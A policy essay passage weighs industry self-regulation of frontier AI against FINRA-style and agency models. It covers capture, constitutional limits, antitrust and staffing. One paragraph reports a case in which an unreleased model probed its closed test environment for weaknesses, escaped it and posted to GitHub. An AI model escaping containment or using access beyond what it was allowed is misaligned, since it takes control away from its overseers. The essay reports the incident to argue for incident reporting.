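Graham Steele, a fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, warns in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. He would accept self-regulation as "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" (Roosevelt Institute, *The Art of Evading Regulation*, 2026), but not as a substitute for one.

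FINRA's record gives this warning some support. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG thought at least 13 qualified.

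FINRA's public majority did not prevent these complaints. Its board has 22 to 25 seats, of which 10 go to the industry, one to the chief executive and the rest to public members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a post on the small blog Bureaucracy Times that needs confirmation, reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority, which would undo a reform that followed the Nasdaq scandal. In March an investor advocate told a House subcommittee that FINRA's revision of its rulebook was a path to "securities industry appeasement" (ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026)).

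Thomas replies that capture threatens every form of regulation, including the present one, in which companies lobby out of public view. He expects developers to want their competitors examined, and thinks a supervisor can watch a dozen firms far more closely than the SEC can watch thousands. He also argues that rules would do little to keep newcomers out, because frontier models already cost billions and compliance would add little to that. This is a good answer about cost, but established companies could also gain from slow approvals or from tests that suit their own models, and compliance would take a larger share of the budget of a company developing cheaper models.

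Thomas's method of choosing governors also has a weakness. On a board of five industry and seven independent governors, three industry governors could reject every new independent candidate, so after two independent governors left, the sides would be level. He does not explain how the board would break such a deadlock. Letting independent governors stay until their successors take over, as FINRA's elected governors do, would prevent it.

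Steele and Thomas both want public oversight, so they differ mainly over how much work to leave to the private body. Steele's warning applies more strongly to the planned Standards Authority, whose founders are choosing its leaders and have no supervisor.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, ask Congress to create a new expert agency instead of an industry body. They argue that AI depends on data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, and that Congress never addressed the problems in those markets. Thomas's proposed body would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and AI systems acting on their own. Even if it worked perfectly, it would leave most of the problems in those markets unaddressed.

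### Private bodies and government power

Thomas designed the supervisor to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars private bodies from using government power without supervision. Brokers have invoked the doctrine against FINRA. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), which campaigns for free markets, thinks no supervisor could satisfy it. WLF lawyer Zac Morgan relies on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires officials with real executive power to take office in prescribed ways, such as Senate confirmation. FINRA's examiners and rule-writers did not take office in any of those ways, and neither would an AI body's staff.

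This objection is to the feature Thomas values most, a private board's independence from politics. Thomas looks to a private board for that independence because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Morgan sees a private board with public power as a way to escape the president's control over the executive branch. Judge Howell's April ruling in the Alpine case favours Thomas, but an appeal could reverse it.

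Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, takes a position between them. In his paper's abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that the government lacks the expertise and speed to test frontier models, and that this is a serious argument for delegating to private experts. But he says that industry self-regulation under outside audit has repeatedly failed in known ways and met constitutional barriers, and that its supporters may not fully acknowledge these problems.

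The Cato Institute would have several private bodies test models, each overseen by the agency that knows its subject: the government's cybersecurity agency for hacking, and the health department for biological risks. CAISI would decide which models need testing and set a minimum standard. A public agency would have to make or promptly review any decision to fine a developer, suspend a model or shut a company out of the market. Courts would accept this arrangement more easily because private experts would not have the final say on these penalties. But it would be complex, since a general-purpose model might need approval from several bodies, and developers might look for the most lenient one.

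A voluntary body avoids the constitutional problem because it uses no government power and companies agree to its tests by contract. Hoefer therefore calls compulsory membership "the constitutional hinge" and wants the administration to start with a voluntary system. But a developer can escape an unwelcome ruling by leaving. An insurer or a large customer could partly solve this by requiring the body's certificate, which would give the certificate force without any delegation of government power.

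### Agreements between rivals

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can usually develop a common safety test, because courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against the harm to competition. An agreement to delay models or stop training them is legally far riskier, since cartels also work by limiting output. Good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work.

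*Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article on self-regulatory organisations for AI, treats antitrust as the main legal limit on private governance. It recommends open procedures, fair treatment of accused members and strict limits on the information that members share. These precautions would protect joint testing from antitrust challenges better than they would protect a joint slowdown. Hassabis's plan for a coordinated slowdown and Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would do the most to restrain a race between developers, but companies are least free to agree on such steps among themselves.

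Congress could make an antitrust exception, as it did for securities dealers in 1938. Thomas suggests a quicker route, in which the president would use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement protected from antitrust law. Developers could then write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI. This would require a president who wanted the agreement and a successor who kept it. Government officials would also need to attend the discussions, because a few companies allowed to discuss safety could easily start discussing prices or ways to exclude smaller competitors.

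### Foreign, open and unwilling developers

Unlike a statute, the Standards Authority cannot cover a developer that refuses to join. Thomas would also apply the body's rules to foreign models without giving their developers votes. Foreign staff could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and he thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company help test the hacking abilities of American models. Under his plan, cloud providers and resellers could not offer a foreign model until the body had certified the American version.

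Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download them. Thomas proposes that the supervisor keep a register of approved models, tested at public expense. A company that deployed one would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. He concedes that determined individuals could still use unapproved models, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. He is probably right about the risk of accidents, but his argument is less reassuring about deliberate attacks, since a criminal needs only one copy of a model and will ignore the register.

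Strict rules for compliant models can also push users towards other models. Kahn's article lists a Fortune story about Hugging Face, which turned to a Chinese model during an automated cyberattack because the safeguards on American models were hindering its defence.

If other governments came to trust American approval, they might rely on it, as many drug regulators rely on the US Food and Drug Administration. But the Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that European and Asian allies will be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body. Kahn adds that no rule about selling models in the United States would apply to a model that a foreign government built for its own army.

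### Speed and staff

Thomas expects the body to update its tests at once, though the supervisor could suspend a change, and to pass larger rules within months. The record of the older bodies suggests this timetable is possible but optimistic. NERC took about four months to file its data-centre standards, which FERC still has to approve, and the SEC can spend up to 240 days on a FINRA rule. Both are faster than Congress usually is. But under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit a model no more than 30 days before release, so if a rule took months to pass, the body would have to write it for models that did not yet exist.

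A public agency would have trouble hiring people who could keep up with frontier AI. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, Kahn reported. The administration had replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Since the leading companies employ many of the best experts, an agency that rejects their former staff has fewer of them to choose from.

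Thomas admits that Congress could, in theory, let an agency pay $1 million salaries and collect its own fees, but says it has never given a direct regulator all the advantages of an SRO. The PCAOB, which regulates auditors, comes close. Fees fund it and it can pay more than the civil service, but accountants elect none of its members. A similar body for AI would answer many of the objections about hiring without letting developers vote on its members. It would not prevent staff from taking secrets to the companies, as KPMG's hires from the PCAOB did, or make the body independent of the administration in power.

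### Where the older cases may mislead

Many of the older bodies gained strength, or gave way to stronger ones, after a failure. Blackouts, corporate fraud and a collapsed factory did terrible harm, but the industries and their regulators survived to change the rules. Thomas argues that some AI accidents could be irreversible, so a body must be able to stop a dangerous model before it does damage. If he is right, the AI industry cannot spend 35 years under voluntary standards, as the electricity companies did, and rely on a disaster to prompt better ones.

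Smaller failures might provide the lessons instead. In one case Kahn describes, OpenAI told an unreleased model to post a result on GitHub while running it in a closed test environment. The model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in the environment, then used what it found to get out and post the result. OpenAI paused its use of the model and developed new safeguards. Incidents like this let developers learn without a catastrophe, but the whole industry can learn from them only if companies report them.

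The same case shows how little an outside inspector might see. While using the model internally, OpenAI found that its existing tests had not captured the risks of models working alone for long periods. INPO's inspectors could watch a control room and recognise bad practice from their own experience at similar plants, and the two professors who exposed the Nasdaq dealers used ordinary price records. Nobody outside an AI company has comparable records of what its unreleased models do. Borrowing staff from competing developers, as Thomas proposes, would narrow the gap, but companies would resist showing trade secrets to their competitors' staff.

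Publicity may also be less useful. The FTC improved the behaviour of games shops by publishing how often each chain sold to children, but a report on how a model helps to make a weapon could be dangerous to publish. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that a body with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for foreign spies. If the body kept its findings secret, the public would have to trust it, as people living near a nuclear plant have to trust INPO.

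### A body now or a law later

Supporters of an industry body argue that in 2026 the alternative to self-regulation is what Thomas calls "episodic, reactive government action", rather than a well-designed law. The export controls in June, which officials lifted after informal negotiations, are an example. A voluntary body could hire testers, try out methods and show which rules are practical. Congress could then give those rules legal force. Kahn has doubts about FINRA as a model but thinks a similar body may be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration will accept.

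The older cases give this argument some support. NERC wrote standards and helped write a bill before the 2003 blackout persuaded Congress to act. Gene synthesis companies developed a screening protocol before some of them asked for a law. Amodei is already asking for a law too.

A body that looks adequate could remove the pressure for the law it was supposed to prepare. Malhotra and colleagues found that even modest voluntary programmes reduced officials' demand for strict regulation, and the accountants' board kept Congress from stepping in for 25 years. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wants a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, along with independent audits. Hoefer would make any mandatory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. That would force lawmakers to check its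 results, but companies would also know when to lobby against renewal.

A roadmap would help show what the founders intend. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could publish a date by which they will support compulsory membership, and commit the Standards Authority to giving its test results to the government. Neither step needs an act of Congress. The companies could still break these promises, but making them would make it harder to present a voluntary body as the finished system.
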